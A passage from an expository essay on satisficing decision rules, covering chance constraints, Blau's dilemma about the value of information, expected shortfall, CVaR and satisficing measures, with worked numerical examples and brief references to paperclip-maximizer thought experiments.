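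This result agrees with the first commenter only because of the numbers chosen. If the utility were n/(n + 9), nine paperclips would have a utility of 0.5, and a gamble with slightly better than even odds could pass. The protection depends on how close the threshold is to the bound. The agent's values also have to be bounded in fact. That is plausible for someone who wants money to spend, because there is only so much she can buy, but less plausible for someone who wants to save lives and thinks each life counts as much as the last.

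Putting an upper limit on expected utility itself does not help. In *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers*, Armstrong later described an agent that keeps its expected utility between two bounds. With bounds of $900 and $950, the agent would reject C, whose expected value is $1,000. But it could accept C if the chance of winning dropped from 1% to 0.9%, because this makes the gamble worse and lowers its expected value to $900.

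Alternatively, the agent can keep the rule and choose more carefully among the actions that pass. It needs some way to choose anyway. A commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that a satisficer may often have several options that are good enough, while a maximizer rarely finds two exactly equal. Dima and colleagues suggest favoring actions whose total has a low variance, meaning that the possible results are close to their average. Among A, B and C, this selects B. But it would also select B over an even chance of $900 or $5,000, even though that gamble never pays less than B.

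Dima and colleagues also see some safety in choosing at random among adequate actions, because a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. This makes sense for a machine with thousands of mostly harmless actions. But the person with three passing options would have only a 64% chance of getting her $900 if she chose at random. If A and B are unavailable, a tie-break can't help her, because D fails and C is the only option that passes.

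Her other option is a different criterion, such as requiring at least a 90% chance of reaching $900, which would let her reject C however large its prize became. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) grants that such a refusal seems right when accepting would mean giving up a sure good for a tiny chance of a vastly greater one, but he argues that nobody can defend this intuition in full generality.

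The difficulty appears in a series of options that starts with nine paperclips for certain. Each later option offers 1,000 times as many paperclips as the one before, with 99% of the previous chance of getting them. Each step looks like an improvement to anyone who wants more paperclips, but after about 22,900 steps the chance of success is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. An agent has to prefer this final gamble to the certain nine if it accepts that every step is an improvement and that, whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C.

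An agent that requires a 90% chance of success would stop at the tenth step, where the chance is 90.4%, and reject the eleventh, where it is 89.5%. The person with the bill can defend stopping there, because a prize a thousand times larger would not pay her bill any better. That defense would not work for a rescue service choosing between a 90.4% chance of saving ten people and an 89.5% chance of saving 10,000, because saving more people is better.

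## Applying the threshold to the probability of success

A person with a $900 bill may care less about what an option pays on average than about how likely it is to pay enough. The success-probability rule considers only that likelihood. An action is good enough if

P(X ≥ t) ≥ 1 − α

where X and t are the outcome and the threshold, as before, and α is the largest chance of failure that the agent will accept. If α is 10%, the required level is 90%.

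At that level, A, B and D pass and C fails, however large its prize. At 95%, only B passes. A and D always get the same result, because the rule doesn't depend on how bad a failure would be.

Requiring a high probability of success is different from maximizing it. An agent who maximizes P(X ≥ t) needs no minimum probability. She would choose B from the full list, and she would choose C if it were the only option, because a 1% chance is better than none. An agent who requires a 90% chance would decide that C is not good enough and look for something else.

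### Heating oil and the P model

The mathematics of the rule grew out of a planning problem in the 1950s. Standard Oil of New Jersey needed a schedule for making, storing and distributing heating oil, and demand depended on the weather. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972) recall in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* that the researchers first modelled the weather as an opponent in a game. The cautious solution assumes that the opponent knows the company's plan and picks the worst possible weather for it. The researchers decided that this "clairvoyant malevolence" described the weather poorly.

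The company's policy was to meet all demand, but a severe enough cold spell could raise demand beyond what it could supply. This had already happened several times, and each time relieving the shortage took emergency measures outside the company's control. The researchers therefore wanted a way to state a policy that would hold almost all the time.

*Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) sets out the general method. The planner looks for the best plan that satisfies a chance constraint, which requires a condition to hold with at least a stated probability. The oil company, for example, could look for the cheapest schedule with at least a 95% chance of meeting demand.

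The planner still has to choose an aim, and Charnes and Cooper studied three in *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (1963). The E model maximizes expected value, and the V model minimizes variance. The P model maximizes the probability of reaching a given level, and Charnes and Cooper offered it as a way to study Simon's satisficing alongside the other two aims.

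Without a constraint, the E model selects C from options A to D, and the other two models select B. The V model would rank a guaranteed payment of $0 equally with B, because both have zero variance. If the planner adds a chance constraint requiring a 90% chance of at least $900, the constraint rules out C, and A and B tie at $900 under the E model.

Charnes and Kirby (1965), in *Some Special P-Models in Chance-Constrained Programming*, explained that people and firms might want a P model because they often prefer a gamble with a good chance of success to one that has a higher expected value but will probably fail. They also pointed out that the agent gains nothing by exceeding the target, so many plans usually tie for best. For example, if the target is $900, a P model treats a certain $900 and a certain $5,000 as equally good.

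The P model is only partly a model of satisficing. It uses Simon's distinction between satisfactory and unsatisfactory outcomes, but its agent looks for the best available chance of success, while Simon's agent stops when he finds something good enough. The chance constraint is closer to Simon's idea because a plan either meets it or does not. In Charnes and Kirby's problems, the agent maximizes the probability of reaching one target while meeting chance constraints on other things. The agent can satisfice instead by setting a required probability of reaching that target too and taking the first plan that meets every constraint.

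### When outcomes follow a normal distribution

Many quantities that add up a large number of small influences roughly follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Two numbers then describe the whole prospect: its mean μ and its standard deviation σ, which measures how widely the outcomes spread around the mean. The probability of success depends only on how many standard deviations the mean is above the threshold:

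P(X ≥ t) = Φ((μ − t) / σ)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is less than z standard deviations above its mean. Φ(z) reaches 90% when z is about 1.28, so a required level of 90% means that (μ − t)/σ must be at least 1.28. Multiplying by σ and rearranging gives

μ − 1.28σ ≥ t

Suppose two investments both have a mean of $1,000, one with a standard deviation of $50 and the other with $100. Both pass the expected-value rule, since their mean is $100 above the $900 threshold. Only the first passes the success-probability rule, because 1,000 − 64 = 936 is above 900 and 1,000 − 128 = 872 is below it. Their chances of paying at least $900 are about 98% and 84%.

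A higher required level needs a larger multiplier, so the agent can tolerate less spread:

| Required level | Multiplier | Largest standard deviation that passes, with a mean of $1,000 and a threshold of $900 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | no limit |
| 80% | 0.84 | $119 |
| 90% | 1.28 | $78 |
| 95% | 1.64 | $61 |
| 99% | 2.33 | $43 |

When the required probability is 50%, the rule is the same as the expected-value rule in dollars, because half of a normal distribution lies above its mean. Below 50%, the multiplier is negative, so a larger standard deviation makes the rule easier to meet. For example, if a person needs only a 10% chance of $900, an investment with a mean of $800 passes only if its standard deviation is at least $78.

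The formula can be badly wrong if the outcomes are not normally distributed. A has a mean of $900 and a standard deviation of $300, so the formula gives $516 and A appears to fail, although its chance of success is exactly 90%. If the agent knows only the mean and the standard deviation, the one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality guarantees at least a 90% chance of success when the mean is at least three standard deviations above the threshold. This test is safe but strict, since with a mean of $1,000 it would allow a standard deviation of only $33.

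### Choosing the required level

The rule does not specify whether to require a 90% chance of success, 95% or some other level. One approach is to work out the level from the costs. Suppose that failing to pay the bill would cost the person a further $1,000 in penalties, and that she can remove any risk of failure by paying $100. Paying is worthwhile if the risk is above 10%, so she should require a 90% chance of success. If removing the risk costs only $50, she should require 95%. But if she knows these costs, she can compare the cost of removing the risk with the expected penalty and does not need a required level. The rule is most useful to someone who cannot put a price on failure, but that person also has the least information for choosing a level.

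In public policy, negotiation often sets the required probability of success. Many governments have adopted the target of keeping global warming below 2°C, but nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases. In the thesis *Uncertainty & Learning in Global Climate Analysis*, Lorenz (2011) argues that people should read such a target as a limit on the probability of crossing 2°C. One study that Lorenz cites found some chance of crossing 2°C even if greenhouse gas concentrations had stayed where they were at the time, so certainty of success was probably impossible. United Nations climate decisions have used the phrase "likely" chance of success, which climate scientists usually take to mean about two in three. Two climate economists in Hamburg used a level of 65%, according to the University of Hamburg's *New Study Combines Target and Cost-Risk Trade-off based Approaches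 for Decision Making* (2026).

Comparing the best expected result at each level also helps in choosing one. In an example from Society of Actuaries exam material, an investor divides $1,000 among a stock, a bond and a gamble, and requires some minimum probability of not losing money. At 50%, he can put everything into the gamble, for an expected return of $152. Raising the level to 90% lowers the expected return by less than $4. At 95% it falls to about $111, and at 99% to about $86, because he has to move most of the money into the bond. An investor who saw these figures might well choose 90%, but he might choose 99% if the bond paid better.

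The agent must also specify what the level applies to. Charnes and colleagues distinguish individual constraints, which set a level for each requirement separately, from joint constraints, which set one level for meeting all of them together. If an oil company has ten depots and each has an independent 90% chance of meeting its local demand, the chance that all ten do so is only about 35%. The chance of success falls in the same way when an agent takes a risk at each of several steps.

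The verdict changes abruptly at whatever level the agent sets. If A's chance of paying nothing rose from 10% to 11%, A would fail at the 90% level, even if its prize rose to $1 million. D would still pass, though it never pays more than $900. The agent would give up a great deal to reduce a risk from 11% to 10%, but nothing to reduce it from 10% to 1%. She could treat the limit as vague, as Peterson suggested for negligible risks, and use her judgment in borderline cases. The change would then be less abrupt, but she would still see no benefit in reducing a risk well inside the limit.

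By choosing between actions at random, a person can bring her overall risk within the limit, but she may then have to abandon her plan partway through. She could again put one red ball and ten white ones in a bag, planning to take B if she draws red and the gamble with the 11% risk if she draws white. Her overall chance of failure is 10/11 of 11%, or exactly 10%, so the plan passes. But if she draws a white ball, she faces an 11% risk and has to refuse the gamble if she applies the rule again, so she could carry out the plan only if she did not look at the ball.

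### Blau's dilemma

Information normally helps a decision-maker or, at worst, makes no difference, because she can ignore it. Planners measure its benefit by the expected value of perfect information. *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* (1970) explains that this is how much better they could expect their plans to be if they knew the outcomes of uncertain events in advance. It is also the most they should pay for any survey.

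In *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (1974), R. A. Blau showed that this value can be negative under a chance constraint. His example was a linear program, but a choice between two actions shows the same problem. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the world is in a bad state. The first action is free and fails only in the bad state. The second costs $10 and never fails. The agent wants to spend as little as possible while keeping the risk of failure at or below 10%.

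Without information, the free action has a 10% risk of failure, so it passes and she spends nothing. Now suppose she learns the state before she chooses and applies the same limit to what she then knows. In the good state, the free action cannot fail, so she takes it. In the bad state, it is certain to fail, so she has to pay $10 for the safe action. Her expected cost is 0.9 × $0 + 0.1 × $10 = $1. The free information has made her $1 worse off on average, and she would pay up to $1 to avoid receiving it.

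Blau found, more strangely still, that perfect information could be worth less than imperfect information from a sample. In the same example, suppose a test detects the bad state half the time and never gives a false alarm. It gives an alarm 5% of the time, and she then has to pay $10. If there is no alarm, the chance of the bad state falls to about 5.3%, and she can take the free action. Her expected cost is $0.50, half of what it is with the perfect test.

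Any informative test here could give a result that raises the probability above the limit. The revised probabilities must average to the original 10%, so if some results lower the probability, others must raise it.

Information can also help under the rule. Suppose the chance of the bad state is 11%. Without information, the free action is too risky, so she has to spend $10. If she learns the state, she spends $10 only 11% of the time, or $1.10 on average, which saves her $8.90. At least if she cannot mix the two actions, she would pay $1 to avoid the information when the risk is 10%, but $8.90 to get it when the risk is 11%.

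Lorenz and his co-authors describe a similar case in climate policy. The climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide has three equally likely values, and the policymaker accepts up to a 50% risk of crossing the temperature threshold. A cheap plan works only if the sensitivity is low, a medium plan works if it is low or middling, and an expensive plan always works. Without further information, the medium plan is acceptable because its risk is one in three. If scientists first discover the true value, the policymaker has to choose the cheapest plan that works for that value. If the plans cost 1, 2 and 6 trillion dollars, the discovery raises the average cost from 2 trillion to 3 trillion. Lorenz and his co-authors show that this problem also arises when scientists only narrow the range of possible values.

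The dilemma arises only if a person can learn something before acting. The person choosing among A to D cannot, so it does not affect her. Lorenz and his co-authors likewise consider chance constraints satisfactory where people can safely ignore the possibility of learning, but reject them for climate policy.

### The dispute over chance constraints

Blau's example started an argument in the journal *Management Science* that lasted more than a decade. Charnes and Cooper replied first, in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1975). They wrote that Blau "believes" he has found a dilemma, and complained that he had only sketched his broader claims about Bayesian and classical statistics.

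In *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981), Hogan, Morris and Thompson went further than Blau. They compared chance constraints with recourse models, in which the planner can correct a shortfall later and counts the cost of doing so. An oil company using a recourse model would count the cost of emergency supplies instead of limiting how often it needed them. Hogan, Morris and Thompson found little evidence that people who used chance constraints took the necessary care, and concluded that the method was "seriously deficient as a modeling technique".

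In *Response to “Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming”* (1983), Charnes and Cooper answered that their critics had used a contrived example and analyzed it wrongly. Hogan, Morris and Thompson said in *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response* (1984) that this was a side issue and did not change their conclusions.

An error in one example would not remove the dilemma. The case with two actions needs only a few lines of arithmetic, and Lorenz and his co-authors credit Irving LaValle with rigorously confirming the problem in 1986. The remaining dispute was whether the fault lay in the limit itself or in how Blau had used it.

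Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, traced this kind of behavior to a breach of independence, one of the conditions of expected-utility maximization. Independence requires an agent who prefers one prospect to another to keep that preference when both are mixed with the same third prospect in the same proportion. The agent in the example breaks this condition. She would rather pay $10 than fail for certain, because certain failure exceeds her limit. But her preference reverses if each of these has only a 10% chance of happening and she otherwise succeeds for free, because a 10% chance of failure is within her limit and costs less than a 10% chance of paying $10.

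Wakker showed that anyone who breaks independence will refuse free information in some situation. The agent can foresee that she would pay the $10 if she learned the state was bad, but she now prefers a plan in which she does not pay, so she would rather not know. His argument assumes that the news changes nothing else, such as her mood or her tastes, and that she cannot commit in advance to the free action.

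Breaking independence does not have to make *perfect* information unwelcome. Schlee (1991), in *The Value of Perfect Information in Nonlinear Utility Theory*, proved that an agent never loses by it if she satisfies a weaker condition: replacing the outcomes of a prospect with others that are at least as good must not make the prospect worse. The agent in the example breaks this condition as well. She thinks that paying $10 is better than failing. Yet if someone replaced her 10% chance of failing with a 10% chance of paying $10, she would count the change as a loss. (Schlee's proof assumes preferences without sudden jumps, which a strict limit does not provide, but the inconsistency is the same.)

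### Putting a price on failure

The agent's inconsistency suggests one answer to Blau, which is that he left out a benefit of learning the state. Learning it raises the agent's expected cost by $1 but reduces her chance of failure from 10% to zero, and Blau's measure gave that reduction no value.

Suppose the person who needs $900 can look inside A's envelope before choosing. She takes A if the envelope contains $1,000 and B if it is empty. Her expected payoff rises from $900 to $990, so the information is worth $90 even though she still requires a 90% chance of success. This requirement causes no problem here because an empty envelope is already a loss in dollars, whereas in Blau's case the costs don't include failure at all.

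Suppose the agent in the two-action example counts each failure as a loss of $50. Without information, the free action has an expected loss of $5, which is better than paying $10. If she learns the state, she pays $10 only in the bad state, for an expected cost of $1, so the information is now worth $4. If she counted a failure as a loss of only $5, she would take the free action even when she knew it would fail, and the information would be worth nothing. Its value is never negative, whatever loss she assigns to a failure, because she is now minimizing one expected total and can always ignore what she learns.

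In *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models* (1985), R. Jagannathan used a trade-off of this kind to avoid the negative values. LaValle objected in *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”* (1987) that Jagannathan had solved a different problem and so had not refuted Blau. In *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* (1987), Robert Nau used a numerical example of Jagannathan's to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming.

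LaValle was right that a price and a limit are different rules. In the two-action example, a price of $100 per failure leads to the same choices as the 10% limit when there is no information, because the free action's expected loss exceeds the safe action's $10 cost only if its risk is above 10%. But if the safe action cost $20, the same price would allow a risk of up to 20%, while the limit would still be 10%. Blau's result therefore still counts against the limit, and it gives no reason to keep the limit if the agent can find a sensible price.

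Lorenz and his co-authors recommend trading off risk against cost in climate policy, using a method they call cost-risk analysis. The policymaker minimizes wC + R, where C is the cost of cutting emissions, R is the probability of crossing the temperature threshold, and w is the increase in risk she would accept to save one unit of cost. They admit that w is hard to choose, but think choosing it may be easier than putting a money value on every kind of climate damage, including deaths and lost species.

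More recently, the Hamburg economists Vito Avakumović and Benjamin Blanz tried to leave less to that choice. They kept a penalty for damage they could not quantify and added explicit estimates for agriculture, labor productivity and health. These estimates accounted for 58% of the risk represented by a 2°C target at the 65% level. In their updated climate model, cost-risk analysis and a fixed target also led to nearly the same outcomes, so replacing the limit with a price need not change the recommended policy much.

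### Applying the limit to the whole policy

An agent who does not want to assign a penalty to failure can instead apply the limit once, to her whole policy. A policy specifies what she will do in each state, and its overall chance of failure must not exceed 10%. In the two-action example, she can plan to take the free action whatever she learns. This policy fails only in the bad state, so its chance of failure is 10%, which is within the limit. Her expected cost is zero with or without the information, so Blau's loss disappears. More generally, any policy that meets the limit without the information still meets it with the information, because she can ignore what she learns.

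In 1965, nine years before Blau's article, Charnes and Kirby distinguished the two ways of applying a limit. A total chance constraint uses the probabilities of everything that might happen, while a conditional one uses the probabilities that remain after the agent has seen the earlier events. Blau's loss arises when the agent has a total constraint before the news and a conditional one afterward.

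The whole-policy limit runs into difficulty when the agent learns that the state is bad. The free action is now certain to fail, and $10 would prevent the failure, but under her policy she takes the free action anyway. Her only justification is that she would have succeeded if the state had been good. In the climate example, the cheapest policy under a 50% limit would involve no cuts if the sensitivity turned out to be high, since the overall risk would be only one in three. Lorenz and his co-authors call this a "questionable recommendation". It conflicts with consequentialism, the principle that only present and future results should affect a decision. As Schlee notes, the economist Mark Machina has argued that agents willing to give up this principle need never refuse free information.

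Consequentialism is hard to give up when $10 would prevent a failure, but a whole-policy limit is easier to defend when nothing can prevent the failure. Suppose the oil company learns that the coming winter will be colder than its supplies can cover. If it applies a 90% limit to this winter alone, every schedule fails, so the limit cannot help it choose among them. If the limit covers all winters, the company can have a policy that meets the limit and includes a plan for sharing out the oil in a winter like this one.

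## Counting how far an action may fall short

Options A and D both have a 90% chance of paying the $900 the person needs, so the success-probability rule always treats them alike. But if A fails she is $900 short, while if D fails she is only $100 short. If a friend would lend her $100 but not $900, she has good reason to prefer D.

The shortfall of an outcome is the amount by which it falls below the threshold, or zero if it reaches the threshold. An action's expected shortfall is the average of its possible shortfalls, each weighted by its probability:

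E[max(t − X, 0)]

A's expected shortfall is 0.1 × $900 = $90, B's is $0, C's is 0.99 × $900 = $891, and D's is 0.1 × $100 = $10. If the person accepts an expected shortfall of up to $20, B and D are good enough, but A and C are not. With a threshold of $900, none of the three main rules accepts D and rejects A.

### Capping the outcomes or capping the average

Suppose each dollar up to $900 is worth the same to her and any further dollar is worth nothing. Her utility for an outcome is then min(X, t), which is the threshold minus the shortfall. Averaging over the outcomes gives

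E[min(X, t)] = t − E[max(t − X, 0)]

so maximizing this capped utility is the same as minimizing expected shortfall.

The expression min(E[X], t) looks similar, but it averages the outcomes first and caps the result afterward.

| Option | Expected shortfall | Outcomes capped, then averaged | Outcomes averaged, then capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $90 | $810 | $900 |
| B | $0 | $900 | $900 |
| C | $891 | $9 | $900 |
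| D | $10 | $890 | $890 |

If the cap is applied after averaging, C's 1% chance of $100,000 averages to $1,000, which the cap reduces to $900, so C looks as good as a certain $900. If the cap is applied to each outcome before averaging, the prize counts as only $900, and C is worth $9 however large the prize becomes.

The commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* who raised the 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips traced the problem to this distinction. Armstrong's AI in effect caps the average at nine. The commenter found it more natural for a satisficer to cap the outcomes, which makes the gamble worth 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ paperclips, far less than a certain nine. The two are easy to confuse. Another commenter wanted to build satisfaction into the utility function, and proposed a utility of 9 whenever the expected number of paperclips is at least nine. This also caps the average, so the gamble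 would still satisfy the AI.

Some rules that measure shortfall have no cap. The learning rule in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* calculates how far an action's average is above or below the threshold, then multiplies that difference by the action's share of past trials. On that measure, C has a surplus of $100 and D has a shortfall of $10.

### Why the agent must accept some shortfall

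If the person requires the full $900, capped utility leads back to the worst-case rule, as does any utility function that is flat above the threshold. An action with probability p of missing the threshold t by an amount m has an expected shortfall of at least pm, because outcomes above the threshold can't offset the miss. Its expected capped utility, E[min(X, t)], is therefore at most t − pm, so it can reach t only if the chance of failure is zero.

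An agent with capped utility can become a maximizer by getting as close to the threshold as possible. Armstrong worried that such an AI would obsessively count the paperclips it already had. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that it has miscounted and is one short, another count could slightly reduce its expected shortfall, and so could the count after that.

Alternatively, the agent can state an expected shortfall, s, that it is willing to accept:

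E[min(X, t)] ≥ t − s

An AI that accepts an expected shortfall of 0.01 paperclips could stop counting long before its chance of error was one in a million.

This limit restricts large misses more than small ones. If the expected shortfall is at most s, the chance of missing by m or more is at most s/m, because a higher chance would by itself push the average shortfall above s. With a limit of $20, for example, the chance of being at least $400 short is at most 5%. But a guaranteed payment of $885 also meets the limit, even though it always falls $15 short of the bill.

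A 1-in-60 chance of getting nothing, with $900 otherwise, has the same $15 expected shortfall as the certain $885. If the person thinks the gamble is worse, she can average the squares of the shortfalls instead, which gives 225 for the certain payment and 13,500 for the gamble. *Multi-period Mean-Buffered Probability of Exceedance in Defined Contribution Portfolio Optimization* (Dang and Chen, 2025) describes investment strategies that minimize squared shortfall below a fixed target.

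A limit on expected shortfall still faces Blau's dilemma. A 10% chance of falling $100 short is an expected shortfall of only $10, but the expected shortfall rises to $100 if the agent learns that the bad state has occurred. Maximizing capped utility avoids the problem, as maximizing any expected utility does.

### The average of the worst outcomes

Investors often judge a risk by its conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes up to a chosen total probability, such as the worst 5%. Finance writers also call this "expected shortfall", but here that term always means the average amount below the threshold. An agent can satisfice using CVaR by requiring, for example, that the worst 20% of outcomes average at least $900.

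Suppose two prospects each pay $1,000 with probability 95%. One pays $700 the rest of the time, and the other pays nothing. They have the same probability of success, but their worst outcomes are very different:

- If the bad outcome is $700, the worst 15% consists of the 5% chance of $700 and a further 10% at $1,000. Its average is (0.05 × $700 + 0.10 × $1,000) / 0.15 = $900.
- If the bad outcome is nothing, the worst 15% averages only $667. The agent has to include the worst 50% before the average reaches $900, because (0.05 × $0 + 0.45 × $1,000) / 0.50 = $900.

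If the agent applies the requirement to the worst 20% of outcomes, the first prospect passes and the second fails. If she applies it to all outcomes, it becomes the expected-value rule in dollars, and both pass. As the fraction shrinks toward zero, the requirement becomes the worst-case rule, and both fail.

The requirement also guarantees a minimum probability of success. If the chance of getting less than $900 were 20% or more, the worst 20% of outcomes would all be below $900, and so would their average. Any action that passes at the 20% level therefore has more than an 80% chance of success.

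Engineers use the term "buffered probability of failure" for the fraction whose average just reaches the threshold. According to *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions* (2018), Rockafellar and Royset introduced it in 2010 for designing structures. *Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization* (2021) divides it into the probability of failure and the probability of near-failure. These are 5% and 10% for the prospect that can pay $700, and 5% and 45% for the one that can pay nothing. The name "near-failure" suits a bridge whose load can take any value, because the buffer then consists of the loads that the bridge only just withstood. It is an odd name here, where the buffer consists of receiving $1,000 when $900 is enough.

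For a prospect with one good outcome g and one bad outcome b, the fraction has a simple formula if g is above the threshold. With q as the chance of the bad outcome, it is

q(g − b) / (g − t)

This fraction is the chance of failure divided by the largest chance that the expected-value rule would allow. Both prospects have a 5% chance of failure. The rule would allow up to 33⅓% for the first and 10% for the second, so their fractions are 15% and 50%. If the fraction is above 100%, the expected value is below the threshold.

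### Brown and Sim's satisficing measures

To use CVaR, a person must choose a fraction, but few people know whether they care about their worst 5% or 20% of outcomes. Brown and Sim (2009), in *Satisficing Measures for Analysis of Risky Positions*, argue that people find it much easier to state a target. One of their measures starts from the target and finds the smallest fraction of outcomes, counted from the worst, whose average reaches it. An action's score is 1 minus this fraction. The prospect that can pay $700 scores 0.85, the one that can pay nothing scores 0.50, and a certain $900 scores 1.

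This is one of many possible satisficing measures. Huang (2018), in *Data-driven satisficing measure and ranking*, restates Brown and Sim's conditions for a score to count as one:

- An action that always reaches the target gets the highest possible score.
- An action that never reaches it gets zero.
- An action that pays at least as much as another in every case scores at least as high.
- If a sure bonus added to an action shrinks to zero, the score returns smoothly to what it was without the bonus.

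The probability of success meets all four conditions. Brown and Sim proved that any such score corresponds to a series of increasingly strict tests, and that an action's score is the level of the strictest test it passes. Each test has a risk measure, which is the amount of guaranteed money someone would have to add for the action to pass. At the 20% level, A's worst outcomes average $500, so A needs another $400, while D's average $850, so D needs another $50.

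The measure based on CVaR also has a close connection to capped utility. Huang, following Brown and Sim, shows that its score equals

max over w > t of E[min((X − t) / (w − t), 1)]

This is an expected utility capped at some level w above the threshold, with w chosen to give the action its highest score. For both prospects, the best w is $1,000. The utility is then 0 for $900, 1 for $1,000 or more, −2 for $700 and −9 for $0. The scores are 0.95 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.85 and 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.50, as before.

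Because the cap is above the threshold, some surplus counts, so the measure can rank actions differently than expected shortfall does. A and D both score zero. C scores about 0.001 because the worst 99.9% of its outcomes average $900, so it ranks above D. A person who needs only $900 should not use this score to choose between C and D.

Brown and Sim also wanted a measure that rewards spreading money across several risks. Suppose someone holds the prospect that pays nothing 5% of the time, and she exchanges it for half shares in two independent copies. Her probability of getting at least $900 falls from 95% to about 90%, because one bad result now leaves her with $500. The score based on CVaR stays at 0.50, and her expected shortfall falls from $45 to about $40. If she judged only by the probability of success, she would prefer not to spread the risk, even though spreading it reduces her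 chance of getting nothing from 5% to 0.25%.

When every option is poor, however, spreading the risk may be a bad idea. If a gamble has a 10% chance of paying $1,000 and otherwise pays nothing, half shares in two independent gambles of this kind have only a 1% chance of paying $1,000 in total. In *Aspirational Preferences and Their Representation by Risk Measures*, Brown, De Giorgi and Sim (2012) extended the theory to people who prefer to diversify except among options they dislike enough.

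### How the target affects a choice

In *The Impact of a Target on Newsvendor Decisions*, Chen, Long and Perakis applied the measure to a classic ordering problem, in which a seller must buy stock before knowing the demand. They criticize the probability of success for ignoring the size of a loss. They also extend the score below zero for cases in which the average of all outcomes misses the target. In those cases, the seller looks for the largest fraction of outcomes, counted from the best down, whose average reaches the target.

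Suppose each newspaper costs the seller $1 and sells for $2, unsold copies are worthless, and demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 copies. He can guarantee a $100 profit by ordering 100 copies. If his target is $110, his best order under the measure is 120 copies, and the worst 40% of outcomes then average $110. If his target is $125, the highest expected profit he can get, he orders 150. If it is $140, he orders 160, and only the best 80% of outcomes average that much. Chen and colleagues prove that, in general, a higher target leads to a larger order, which makes sense because a small order limits how much the seller can earn.

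An order of 120 copies is hard to justify for a seller who needs only $110. If he orders 110 copies, he has a 90% chance of making $110 and an expected shortfall of $1. If he orders 120, the chance falls to 85% and the expected shortfall rises to $2.25. The measure used to choose the order was meant to take the size of losses into account, but it favors 120 copies because it also counts the extra $10 he would make if he earned $120.

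Dang and Chen studied a similar choice between fixing a target and fixing a fraction, for people saving for a pension. A saver might worry about having less than $100,000 at retirement. To use CVaR, she would have to pick a fraction, such as the worst 5% of outcomes, and calculate her average savings across it. Buffered probability lets her start from the $100,000 and find how large a fraction of outcomes, counting up from the worst, averages that amount. They used 88 years of American market data to model a saver who divides her money between shares and a safe asset.

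If the saver fixed her whole plan at the start, the two methods gave nearly identical results. If she recalculated along the way, the CVaR method moved its cut-off between bad and acceptable outcomes as her wealth changed, while the buffered method stayed closer to her dollar target. For the same average final wealth, the buffered method gave better results at the 5th and 95th percentiles but a noticeably lower median. A saver mainly worried about poverty in old age might accept the lower median.

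### Plans with many uncertain parts

A company planning to supply 500 customers faces 500 uncertain demands at once. Jaillet, Jena and colleagues proposed the S-model, a general framework for such problems, in *Satisficing Models under Uncertainty*. Each plan x has a tolerance set T(x), which contains every combination of uncertain quantities under which the plan meets all its requirements. A satisficing criterion gives each plan a score. A plan that works whenever another does must score at least as high as the other, and a plan that never works must get the lowest possible score.

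Jaillet and colleagues proved that every criterion of this kind has the same form. The planner considers sets of possible outcomes, U(α), gives each one a score ρ(α), and looks for the plan and set with the highest score such that the plan works throughout the set:

maximize ρ(α) subject to U(α) ⊆ T(x)

Charnes and Cooper's P model is a special case of the framework, in which a plan's score is the logarithm of the probability that it works. The framework does not account for how far a plan falls short when it fails, because two plans that work under exactly the same conditions must get the same score.

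The P-model is hard to solve when many factors are uncertain, since even calculating one plan's probability of success can take a lot of computation. The T-model is a simpler version of the S-model for independent uncertain factors. It gives each factor a range and requires the plan to work whenever every factor stays within its range. Multiplying the factors' probabilities of staying within their ranges gives a lower bound on the plan's probability of success.

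That figure can be far too low. Suppose a requirement fails only if the sum of 15 independent normal quantities is more than three standard deviations above its mean. The true chance of success is 99.87%. But the T-model limits each quantity separately, so it leaves out cases in which one quantity exceeds its limit and the others are low enough to offset it. Jaillet and colleagues' formula for the model gives a probability of only about 2.4%. (Their paper prints 0.45%, apparently a slip.)

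The T-model can still find good plans, because it needs only to rank them well. Jaillet and colleagues tested it on maximum-coverage problems, in which a planner with a limited budget chooses where to build facilities and how much each will supply to each customer before demand is known. The aim is to maximize the chance of meeting every customer's demand. They compared the T-model with a P model and with a model that minimized expected shortfall, giving all three the same random samples of demand. They then tested each plan on 100,000 new samples. These are the average success rates when the models had 500 samples to learn from:

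| Customers | T-model | T-model without the underlying factors | P model | Expected-shortfall model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 89.1% | 83.5% | 83.4% | 83.1% |
| 250 | 79.0% | 63.4% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| 500 | 98.0% | 51.2% | 51.2% | 51.0% |

The last row covers only the six problems that every model could solve. Over all 60 problems with 500 customers, counting unsolved ones as failures, the T-model averaged about 65% and the P model 42%.

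Most of the T-model's advantage came from extra information. It was given the independent factors behind the customers' demands, while the other models used only the sampled combinations. When Jaillet and colleagues gave it just the demands, and wrongly treated these as independent, it did no better than the other models.

The expected-shortfall model did about as well as the P model and was often much faster. With 100 customers and 1,000 samples, it took 0.6 minutes on average, compared with 121 minutes for the P model and 1.3 for the T-model. The P model needs an extra yes-or-no variable for each sample to record whether the plan succeeded, but calculating an expected shortfall doesn't require one.

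With 500 customers, the P and expected-shortfall models produced plans that failed almost half the time, but the average shortfall was only about 0.3%. Such a plan might suit a company that could cover small shortages from elsewhere, but it would not suit one that had promised to meet every order in full.

### When the size of a miss should not matter

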